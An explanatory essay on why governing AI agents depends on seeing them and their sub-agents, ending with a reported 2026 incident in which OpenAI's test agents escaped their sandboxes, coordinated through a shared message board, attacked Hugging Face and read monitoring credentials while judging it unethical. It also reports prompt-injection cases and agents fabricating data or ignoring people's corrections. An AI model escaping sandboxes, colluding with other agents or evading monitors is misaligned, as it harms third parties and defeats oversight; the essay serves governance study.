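# Monitoring AI agents and their sub-agents as a condition of governance

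## Agents, sub-agents and who can see them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal using tools or services, with limited human supervision. Today's agents run on large language models, as chatbots do. A chatbot drafts an email and a person decides whether to send it, but an agent with access to a mail account can send it itself. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some agents start other agents to do parts of the work. Overseeing agents requires knowing that they exist and what they are doing, and usually no single party knows all of this.

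An agent repeats a short cycle, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report from the Gradient Institute for the Australian government. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. Software around the model, known as the harness, turns the model's text into an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, and feeds the outcome back as new input. An agent asked to find the price of a pump, for example, might search, open a page, find that the price is two years old and try another site without being told to. The harness can also stop at set points and ask a person for approval. Reid and colleagues note that words such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply human understanding or intent.

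An agent's work can involve several parties. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The user gives it instructions. When an employee uses an agent at work, the employee is the user and the employer is the principal. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to users. It need not be the developer that built the underlying model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which puts OpenAI's models into its own products. A service provider operates an outside tool, website or interface that the agent uses, such as a flight-booking site. A compute provider, which for most businesses is a cloud company, supplies the hardware.

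### How sub-agents come into being

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or engages to do part of its task. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Sub-agents arise in four main ways, which differ in who would know about a new one.

The simplest way for an agent to create a sub-agent is to call a copy of itself. It sends a request through the model's programming interface, and a second instance starts work with its own instructions. The company that serves the model receives the request, but the request may look like any other from that customer. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent were lacking.

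Agents can also start specialised workers through a feature of the product they run in. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found five products with this feature. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, the model has one tool for starting a sub-agent and others for sending it input, waiting for it and closing it. The model decides when to start one and what task to give it. OpenHands, another of the five, passes each delegation through the same stream of events as every other action, so the agent's history records it automatically and anyone who has that history can find the sub-agent. However, some workers can run commands on the computer, and a worker could use a command to start another agent. The history would then show the command but not identify it as the start of an agent.

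An agent may instead build a new system, by programming one or fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new examples). The compute provider would see a training job on a customer's account but have no particular reason to connect it with an agent. If the new system runs on other hardware, the original deployer no longer receives its inputs and outputs.

The last way is to engage an agent that someone else runs. Each organisation's logs and monitoring then stop at its own boundary, and neither can inspect how the other's agent works. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity. The outside agent may have sub-agents of its own, and the principal who set the task would have no way of counting them.

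Sub-agents can also outlast the agent that started them. If someone shuts down the parent agent and the stop signal does not reach its sub-agents, they keep running, "invisibly and ungoverned", as Reid and colleagues describe it.

### What visibility means

Chan and colleagues define visibility as "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They chose the word over "transparency" because they thought it somewhat more common among regulators, and they do not otherwise distinguish the two. Much of what developers publish in the name of transparency, such as test results, describes a model before release, whereas visibility concerns agents in use, including those that an organisation builds and runs only for itself. Two agents that share a model can have different tools and prompts, so even a full account of the model does not show what either agent is doing.

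Explainability is separate from visibility. It means being able to understand why a system produced a particular output. A record showing that an agent chose supplier B at 10:14 and sent an order at 10:15 gives visibility, but does not explain why the model preferred supplier B.

### Three governance settings

How much of a system anyone can see depends on who has authority over the agents in it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

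Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. It sets their permissions and can place logging wherever it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Each organisation governs its own agents and relies on the shared framework for assurance about the rest. In an open environment, nobody governs the whole. An agent there may deal with a counterparty agent, meaning one that another organisation or person runs, with no way to tell whose it is. It may not even be clear that the counterparty is an agent.

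A company can move from one setting to another without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers may look like singular governance when it is not. Once a customer uses an agent to communicate with the company, the system includes an agent that the company does not control.

### A purchasing agent and its sub-agents

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer needs 400 replacement pumps. An employee gives the job to a purchasing agent, which a software firm runs for the manufacturer on rented cloud computers. The purchasing agent acts as orchestrator and starts three sub-agents. One searches for suppliers, one checks draft contracts against the manufacturer's terms, and one negotiates price and delivery. The best offer excludes transport, so the negotiator engages a freight agent that belongs to a logistics company.

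The manufacturer is the principal, the employee is the user and the software firm is the deployer. The freight agent is a sub-agent because it does part of the manufacturer's task, but it is also a counterparty agent because another company runs it. The purchasing agent and the three sub-agents it started fall under singular governance; Reid and colleagues treat a company and the vendor that runs its agent as joint deployers. The link to the freight agent is federated if both companies belong to a freight exchange with common rules, and open if the negotiator found the freight agent on the web.

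Reid and colleagues report that Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, and that HappyRobot's agents negotiate carrier rates for freight operators including DHL and Ryder. In both cases, the other side is still wholly or largely human.

Chan and colleagues describe what deployers, service providers and compute providers can see by default, and the table applies their description to the pump order. The rows for the user and the regulator are partly inference.

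| Party | Sees by default | Does not see by default |
|---|---|---|
| User (the employee) | The instruction, the final result and any requests for approval | Messages between the sub-agents; possibly that the freight agent exists |
| Deployer (the software firm) | Inputs and outputs of the purchasing agent and the three sub-agents it started | What the freight agent does after it receives the request |
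| Service provider (a supplier's website) | Requests to its own site | Whether a person or an agent sent them, and what larger task they serve |
| Compute provider (the cloud company) | How much computing the software firm's account uses | What the agents are doing, or how many there are |
| Regulator | Nothing directly | The whole arrangement, until someone reports it or the regulator asks |

The deployer has the widest view in principle, because everything passes through the system it runs. In practice, it can choose not to collect or keep inputs out of respect for users' privacy, and some cloud providers offer business customers terms under which they store no logs. As Chan notes in a plain-language summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, users may know little about what their agents are doing, because they hand work to agents to avoid supervising each step. The compute provider's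 view improves with scale, since a deployment of many thousands of agents uses enough computing to stand out, but four agents buying pumps would not. If the manufacturer ran the agent on its own machines, the table would have no row for the deployer, and no outside company would have a view of the whole order.

### How common such systems are

Systems like the one in the example are still unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found that by mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Agents inside a company sometimes meet by accident, through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Customer-facing systems may pass a query from one agent to a more specialised one, but typically only once, and often with only one agent active at a time. The consultations covered a selection of companies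 and produced no counts, so they are better evidence of how companies use agents than of how widely they use them.

The numbers are better for coding tools. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, observed rapid growth in the use of coding agents from March 2025, with a few products accounting for most of it. How often these agents start sub-agents depends heavily on the model. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested agents on questions about large codebases, a task that suits delegation because the agent has to explore many parts at once. Claude Opus 4.6 started at least one sub-agent in 96.5% of trials and averaged 2.6 per trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a comparable delegation tool but used it in about 1% of trials.

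Later tests show the same spread in how often agents delegate. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a large set of files and write a one-page brief, and nobody told them to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 74 of 100, while Claude Opus 5 and the Codex and Gemini CLI agents never did. Codex did delegate in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex started between 4 and 20 sub-agents per run in one set-up. In 29 of 30 runs those sub-agents wrote no product code, so a person reading only the finished code would have found no direct trace of them.

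Products also differ in when they delegate. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined 354 runs each of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Codex began delegating early, but in 24.3% of its runs it created sub-agents that never worked at the same time. Claude Code began later, and several of its sub-agents were active together for a median of 52.7% of the run. All of these are test runs, and rates in everyday use could be different. Still, they show that a user can't tell from the task or the product's list of features how many agents will work on a job.

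*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. This prominent figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It measures downloads, so it needs care as evidence of what agents are equipped to do.

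Stein collected 177,436 tools from public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Human checkers agreed with the sorting 81% of the time. Stein then found download counts for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in two public software registries. Action tools' share of those downloads rose from 27% to 65%, but they make up only 36% of all the tools published.

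Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, whether or not an agent ever called those tools. The counts leave out ready-made connectors inside chatbots and overrepresent developers who are experimenting. The figure is therefore good evidence that developers are installing more tools that let agents act, but weak evidence about what share of agents' activity consists of actions. Many deployers remain cautious. In a survey Stein cites, 68% restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes.

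Stein also found that the number of public tools grew from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and the number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 to 1,578. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the full period of the study. The use of these tools is the hardest to interpret from outside, because the same browser tool can read a timetable or order 400 pumps. If their share keeps rising, Stein expects tool counts to reveal less about what agents do in particular sectors.

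## Why governance is said to depend on visibility

Usually no single party sees everything that a group of agents does. Srikumar and Nguyen write that major regulators and AI developers now agree that deploying agents safely requires monitoring them in real time. Three works give the reasons for wanting more visibility. Chan and colleagues make the general case. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues from economics and from agency law, the body of law on people who act on behalf of others. Reid and colleagues start from the practical difficulties of running several agents together. Put together, the three works support an argument with five premises, although none of them presents it in this form:

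1. Nobody can enforce a rule without establishing which agent caused an outcome and who answers for it.
2. Stopping an agent can require stopping its sub-agents, and someone has to find them first.
3. Regulators cannot write good rules, or correct bad ones, without knowing how people actually use agents.
4. Tests before release miss the tools, prompts and combinations that users and deployers add later.
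5. Some failures arise only between agents, so checking each agent separately does not reveal them.

If all five claims are true, governing agents requires information about agents in use as well as the models inside them. Chan and colleagues hold all five. Kolt emphasizes enforcement and revising rules most. In Kolt's account, visibility helps people identify problems, intervene and judge whether a governance strategy is working, and it matters especially for proving what caused a harm. Reid and colleagues give the most detailed accounts of attribution, shutting down sub-agents and failures between agents, and they agree with Chan and colleagues that evaluation has to continue after release.

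### The risks, and why sub-agents add to them

Chan and colleagues are concerned that agents can act without human involvement. An agent may take several consequential actions before anyone notices, and the user's expertise no longer limits what it can do. They group the resulting risks into five classes, including malicious use and overreliance. In malicious use, an agent able to carry out a whole scientific project could help someone without the necessary skills develop a weapon, and the authorities would then need a way to identify that person. In overreliance, people hand over high-stakes legal or financial work and cannot tell when the agent gets it wrong.

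Some harms are delayed and diffuse. An agent that interviews and hires staff for a company over several years might favour one group of applicants, and the worst effects might be visible only across many companies. Multi-agent risks arise when agents interact, as in the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. They also arise when many agents are built on the same model and share its flaws. Sub-agents are the remaining class of risk, and can make several of the others worse.

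Each sub-agent is an additional point of failure. It may malfunction, be compromised by an attack or act against the user's intentions, even if the agent that started it works properly. If each of four agents independently had a 2% chance of going wrong on a job, the chance that at least one did would be almost 8%. Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent made a plan, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

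Sub-agents also make an agent harder to stop. If the manufacturer in the pump example cancels its order and the software firm shuts down the purchasing agent, the negotiator may keep working to agree a price with a supplier. Whoever wants to end the job therefore has to stop every sub-agent that could still do harm. When Chan and colleagues wrote, methods for detecting new sub-agents were lacking, so nobody could be sure of having stopped them all. Products that record every delegation have since narrowed this gap, but not for sub-agents outside the deployer's own system. Chan and colleagues conclude only that information about how many sub-agents exist and what they do would help people understand how serious the risks are.

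Some ways of stopping sub-agents do not depend on finding them. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass a stop signal to its sub-agents when it shuts down, which requires a list of them. They also recommend time limits, which work even if nobody knows that a sub-agent exists. But even a one-hour limit is long for an agent that can place an order in seconds, and stopping it sooner requires finding it. Time limits also apply only to agents on platforms that enforce them.

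### How well the other premises hold

Reid and colleagues separate two kinds of attribution in enforcement, establishing which agent caused an outcome and then on whose authority it acted. If several employees' agents share one account, the company may know exactly what an agent did but not for whom. In other cases the harm comes from many steps that were each reasonable, and Reid and colleagues say that investigators can then attribute it only to the whole set of agents. Their remedy is to decide in advance which person or role answers for the system. An organisation that has done this can hold someone responsible without identifying the agent at fault, so the premise that enforcement depends on finding that agent is too strong. Enforcement does always need a link from the harm to at least one person or organisation.

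Revising rules requires different information. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents might find new ways to collude on prices, in which case regulators might need new rules and investigative powers. One agent might also provide both financial and legal services, which separate regulators normally oversee. To respond, a regulator has to know that such things are happening and roughly how often, but does not have to follow individual agents. Stein's study of tool downloads had no access to any agent's logs but still produced useful, if rough, evidence about what developers equip agents to do. Surveys and samples could serve the same purpose.

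The premise about testing is easier to defend. A test before release examines a system as its developer built it, but Chan and colleagues point out that a user or deployer may then train it further, connect it to new tools or change how the software around it structures its work. A bank that builds an agent only for its own use may never give outsiders a chance to find its faults. Srikumar and Nguyen describe two failures in products that had gone through safety testing. Hidden instructions on a web page led Perplexity's Comet agent to visit a user's banking site and extract login details. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot allowed an attacker to send an email that instructed the agent to pass on the user's sensitive files, without the user clicking on anything. Testing missed something important in both cases, though this doesn't show that monitoring would have caught it in time.

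Failures between agents are apparently common. Reid and colleagues report a finding that about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination. They also describe an episode in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and the four spent four days searching for it. Inventing a list is an ordinary error for a language model and creating an empty file is harmless, but together they became a lasting problem, only because the agents shared a file system.

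However, an organisation that governs every agent can look for such failures before deployment. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the whole system in a controlled environment and letting the agents interact over many rounds. When some of the agents belong to other people, nobody can assemble the system in advance, and watching it in use may be the only way to learn how it behaves. The case for visibility is therefore strongest in federated and open settings, although visibility is also hardest to get there.

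### The comparison with employees, companies and governments

Much of the case for visibility rests on a comparison with human delegation. Economists call it a "principal-agent problem" when one party gives work to another who has different aims or knows more. The gap in knowledge exists before the work starts, because a job candidate knows more about their own abilities than the employer does. It persists afterwards, because the employer may not be able to tell how well the employee did the job. Monitoring narrows the gap but takes resources. Kolt argues that AI agents create the same gap, because a company may not know beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised task, or be able to tell afterwards whether it did so effectively and ethically.

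Sub-agents widen the gap because the human principal may know much less about a sub-agent than the agent that appointed it does. Kolt asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the appointing agent or also to the principal. Under agency law, a human agent may normally appoint a sub-agent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal is out of reach. Kolt thinks lawmakers could perhaps adapt this rule to AI agents. For now it is only an analogy, because the leading restatement of American agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

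Chan and colleagues compare visibility into AI agents with three familiar kinds of oversight. Employers supervise their staff and review their performance. Shareholders monitor managers through financial audits, company reports and shareholder meetings. Citizens monitor governments through official records, freedom of information requests and public reports. The people who receive this information usually have some power to act on it. Shareholders can sometimes dismiss managers, courts can enforce directors' legal duties, and citizens can vote for someone else.

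AI agents lack several things that make these arrangements work for people. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can run many copies of one agent, so a single flaw may appear in all of them. Unlike dismissing a problem employee, shutting down one copy leaves the same flaw in the others. Agents are also short-lived. A future employer can check an employee's work history, but a sub-agent may exist for a few minutes and have no lasting identity to attach a record to.

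Punishment does not carry over from human agents to AI agents either. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money", so a fine or a bonus has no obvious effect on them. A developer might try to build an agent that valued its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, whereas the usual worry with human agents is disloyalty. Incentives do little for a customer service agent that gives wrong information because a question is unfamiliar.

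The comparison still holds despite these differences, but it supports a different conclusion. If nobody can usefully punish an agent, penalties have to fall on the people and companies behind it. A record of what the agent did is then not enough unless someone can trace the action through any sub-agents to a developer, deployer or principal. An employer who catches an employee stealing can act against that employee, but a company harmed by an unknown agent cannot act against anyone until it finds out whose agent it was.

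In some respects, AI agents are easier to monitor than people. Kolt notes that a developer can design them to record their activities automatically, can read the intermediate reasoning they write out (though this may not reflect how they reached a decision) and can run experiments on them that would be impossible with human agents. But it is difficult to find someone able to check the records, because AI agents may work much faster than people and may do tasks their supervisors cannot judge.

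Other AI systems could do the checking, but auditors are valuable partly because they are independent of the companies they audit. An AI monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Reid and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### Whether visibility is a precondition

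These works mostly describe visibility in weaker terms than "precondition". Chan and colleagues come closest when they call visibility measures "a necessary feature" of frameworks for governing agents, but they also write that visibility "facilitates" governance, and they recommend further research on the measures before anyone implements them. Kolt treats visibility as one of three principles, alongside liability and inclusivity (designing agents to serve wider interests than those of their users). Reid and colleagues reverse the relationship, calling good governance of how agents interact a precondition for meaningful human oversight.

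Governance and visibility plausibly depend on each other. An organisation has to decide what its agents may do, and what records they must leave, before there is much for anyone to see. People can then use what they see to correct those decisions. Reid and colleagues describe identity, logging and shared records as foundational because other controls depend on them.

The strong claim that there can be no governance without monitoring depends on what counts as visibility. Chan and colleagues define visibility so broadly that even a customer's complaint counts. Under that definition, the claim is almost trivially true, but it gives no reason to monitor anything. If visibility means continuous monitoring, the claim is false, because a deployer can govern an agent's spending without watching it by never giving the agent a payment card.

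The weaker claim is that certain governance tools fail without specific kinds of information. The table applies this claim to six tools. Its entries on licensing, insurance and bans are inferences from how those tools work in other fields.

| Tool | Information it needs | What works without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Who wants to deploy which agents; later, whether they keep to the licence | Refusing a licence to an unsuitable applicant |
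| Liability | A link from the harm to an agent and to someone who answers for it; often, how careful that party was | Making a deployer pay for all harm by its agents, where nobody disputes whose agent it was |
| Insurance | How often agents cause losses, how large the losses are and what caused each one | Cover with a low limit and a cautious price |
| Permission limits | What the task requires; which permissions pass to sub-agents | Technical blocks, such as withholding a password |
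| Bans | Whether anyone is breaking the ban, and who | Taking a product off the market; compliance by law-abiding companies |
| Incident response | That something has gone wrong, which agents took part and which are still running | Shutting down a whole system after someone reports harm |

Tools that act before an agent does need the least information about its behaviour. Liability and insurance need records, but only after the event. Incident response needs information while the agents are still running, and is hampered most when that information is missing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The weaker claim is well supported for incident response, for liability where several parties took part, and for bans that people have a motive to evade. It is poorly supported for permission limits, although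 monitoring can show whether the limits are holding, and Chan and colleagues consider real-time monitoring best suited to clear rules of that kind.

### Constraining agents instead

Some people argue that developers should build limits into agents from the start instead of monitoring them. A deployer can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that cuts it off from other systems, or give it only the tools its task requires. In the pump example, the software firm could prevent the negotiator from committing more than a set sum. Nobody would then need to read its messages to control the manufacturer's spending. The limit would work however fast the agent acted, and nobody would have to collect private data.

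Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter but reply that the limits "assume you can predict failures", and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. For example, the agents searching for the invented contact list wrote to a shared file and looked for information. They needed permission to do both for their ordinary work, so a sensible set of permissions would not have prevented the failure.

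Limits on individual agents can also fail when agents work together. An agent without permission to do something can ask an agent that has it, and the second agent carries out the request. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. According to Reid and colleagues, agents built on language models are particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend passing on narrower permissions at each step and rechecking authority before each sensitive action. Because these remedies are again constraints, the problem does not show that monitoring is irreplaceable, but the constraints themselves need some visibility, since nobody can check a sub-agent's authority without knowing on whose behalf it is acting.

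Tight limits make an agent less flexible. Kolt notes that principals cannot keep close control of an agent without losing much of the benefit of delegating. Reid and colleagues found the same trade-off in industry, where companies tightly restrict their customer-facing agents, leaving the agents less able to solve problems. A short list of permissions may be enough for an agent that reads forms, but a general assistant with a web browser needs so much freedom that limits alone leave many failures possible.

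### Relying on liability after harm

A government could leave monitoring to companies and hold them liable for harm their agents cause. Kolt supports liability as a way to compensate victims and to make developers, deployers and users more careful. A deployer that expected to pay for its agents' mistakes would have a reason to monitor the agents as closely as the risk justified, without a regulator telling it how.

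However, a victim first has to prove what happened. Kolt calls the central difficulty the "many hands problem", in which the companies that built the model and other components, the deployer and the user may all have contributed to the harm. They may also blame the agent's autonomy. If the manufacturer received 800 pumps instead of 400, it could not tell without records whether its employee gave a bad instruction, the negotiator doubled the order or the supplier made an error. Even if the law made deployers liable for their agents without proof of carelessness, the victim would still have to show whose agent was responsible. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring agent might not even know that an agent was involved.

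Liability depends on records, but it can also discourage record-keeping. A deployer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep few logs, unless a court can hold the absence of logs against it. Chan and colleagues suggest that courts could change this incentive by considering compliance with visibility standards when they decide the liability of users who run their own agents. They compare this to American health privacy law, under which following standards for removing patients' identities can reduce fines.

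### Seeing without the power to act

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that visibility is "not by itself sufficient", because the people whom agents harm may lack the power to intervene however much anyone knows about the agents' activities. They cite *Seeing without knowing* (2018), in which Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford examine the limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. Kolt similarly writes that monitoring identifies problems but "does not penalize or prevent them".

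In AI Village, a public experiment, agents kept searching for the contact list even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before someone stepped in. Reid and colleagues report that another agent, o3, spread false information for months. Anyone could see the problem, but only the operator could remove the agent, and the Village eventually banned it.

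A party with the power to act may not want to. Chan and colleagues note that stopping an agent may cause further failures or put its user at a competitive disadvantage. A deployer with complete logs may therefore leave a harmful but profitable agent running, while a regulator that would stop it has no access to the logs.

This objection does not refute the case for visibility, because a regulator with the power to shut down an agent still has to know which one to shut down. But a proposal for monitoring is incomplete unless it also settles who receives the information and what they may do with it. Reid and colleagues recommend that human reviewers inside a company have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or reverse its actions. Chan and colleagues suggest research on increasing public influence over how companies develop and deploy AI.

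## What went unseen in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI controlled the computers the agents ran on, so it could have shut them down at any time, but it learned of the break-in only a week after it ended. This was the reverse of the AI Village case, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not see what they were doing.

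Several other incidents in 2026 came to light late. The Hugging Face case is the best documented because both companies published accounts of it and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a short piece of data, the flag, from its target. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with such work. Each agent ran in a sandbox that should have cut it off from the internet and the other agents.

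Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its incident report of August 2026 that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They could all reach one shared store of software packages, where some noticed traces of other agents. On 8 July, agents began leaving each other messages there.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board by 13 July. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

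The agents on the board could soon produce the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took login details for several internal systems and copied four private collections of code.

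Nobody at OpenAI had arranged for these agents to work together, but some of them became orchestrators. One, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name), sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that led back to PHASEONE[big]. The agents were in effect using one another as sub-agents, but OpenAI had launched each of them separately, so a record of which agent started which would not have shown this delegation.

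### Warnings before the attack

Agents had started leaving notes two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed wrote a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began writing their own. By 26 May, some agents had used the store to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI reports that an internal team observed both the message board activity and the unauthorized internet access at around this time, but mentions no response.

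Agents gained administrator control of the store on 26 June. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded the store late on 4 July. The outage triggered a second alarm, and this time responders discovered the administrator access. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

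OpenAI's responders identified the message board on 27 June, but the company acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or realise why the agents' messages mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

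The decision of 27 June was probably harder than it looks in hindsight, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe software and their ordinary work can resemble an attack. But by then the responders knew that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, which was not part of the test.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its security systems collect signals from across the company, and a language model separates real threats from routine noise. Correlating several signals revealed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they first obtained data from its production systems.

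A later technical timeline from Hugging Face is less favourable, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Several security layers produced signals during the attack, but the severity of the alerts did not rise as it should have, and the signals were not correlated while the attack was running. The two accounts can both be true if the correlation came late, as one of Hugging Face's repairs suggests. The attack had begun on a Saturday, and Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

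Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attackers' actions, with more than 17,000 logged events. Its staff first tried to analyze it with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers, and completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. They still could not tell from the record whose agents these were. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could say that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model powered it.

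OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about unusual account activity. The alarm concerned actions against OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and nothing yet connected the alarm to that attack. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alarm. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

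On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials OpenAI was asking about, because its own investigation had shown that the attacker took them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account in its own records. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

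Attribution took nine days from the start of the attack and depended partly on luck. If the agents had not later attacked OpenAI's own systems, the alarm of 19 July would not have sounded, and OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to look for Hugging Face's credentials.

Finding every agent took longer still. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July, it found another version of the model still running and shut that down too. OpenAI controlled all the computers involved, so its search was easier than a search for sub-agents spread across several companies would be.

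### Why OpenAI's records raised no alarm

OpenAI had the most revealing record from the beginning. Its transcripts contained each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. The agents were frank in this reasoning. When one found the board, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway.

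These transcripts were not hard to find once someone knew what to look for. When the investigators needed a fuller set, OpenAI retrieved 1,196 of them with a simple text search for the part of the store that held the message board. Before the attack, nobody had a reason to run that search, and the transcripts were far too long to read without one, with many running to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

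OpenAI already used automated systems to read agents' reasoning, but it had concentrated them on the coding agents its own staff used. Research runs, including tests such as ExploitGym, received less attention. The tools covering the research network looked for signs of a conventional security breach, such as scanning or unusual account activity. They could detect some effects of the agents' cooperation but did not read what the agents wrote to each other.

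Responsibility inside the company was also unclear. OpenAI writes that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. To a security responder, the message board was misused infrastructure, but someone who studied how models behave might have been more worried that separate agents had learned to find and help each other.

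Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and testing. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

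That estimate is plausible, given how openly the agents described their plans, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, an alert reached the right people, who identified its cause and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This change addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than more data would.

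### Reconstructing the attack afterwards

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts and supplied the larger set after they pointed out gaps. To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They estimate that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. A small share of the agents' communication took place outside the board.

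Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they handed most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents of their own. They used about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive.

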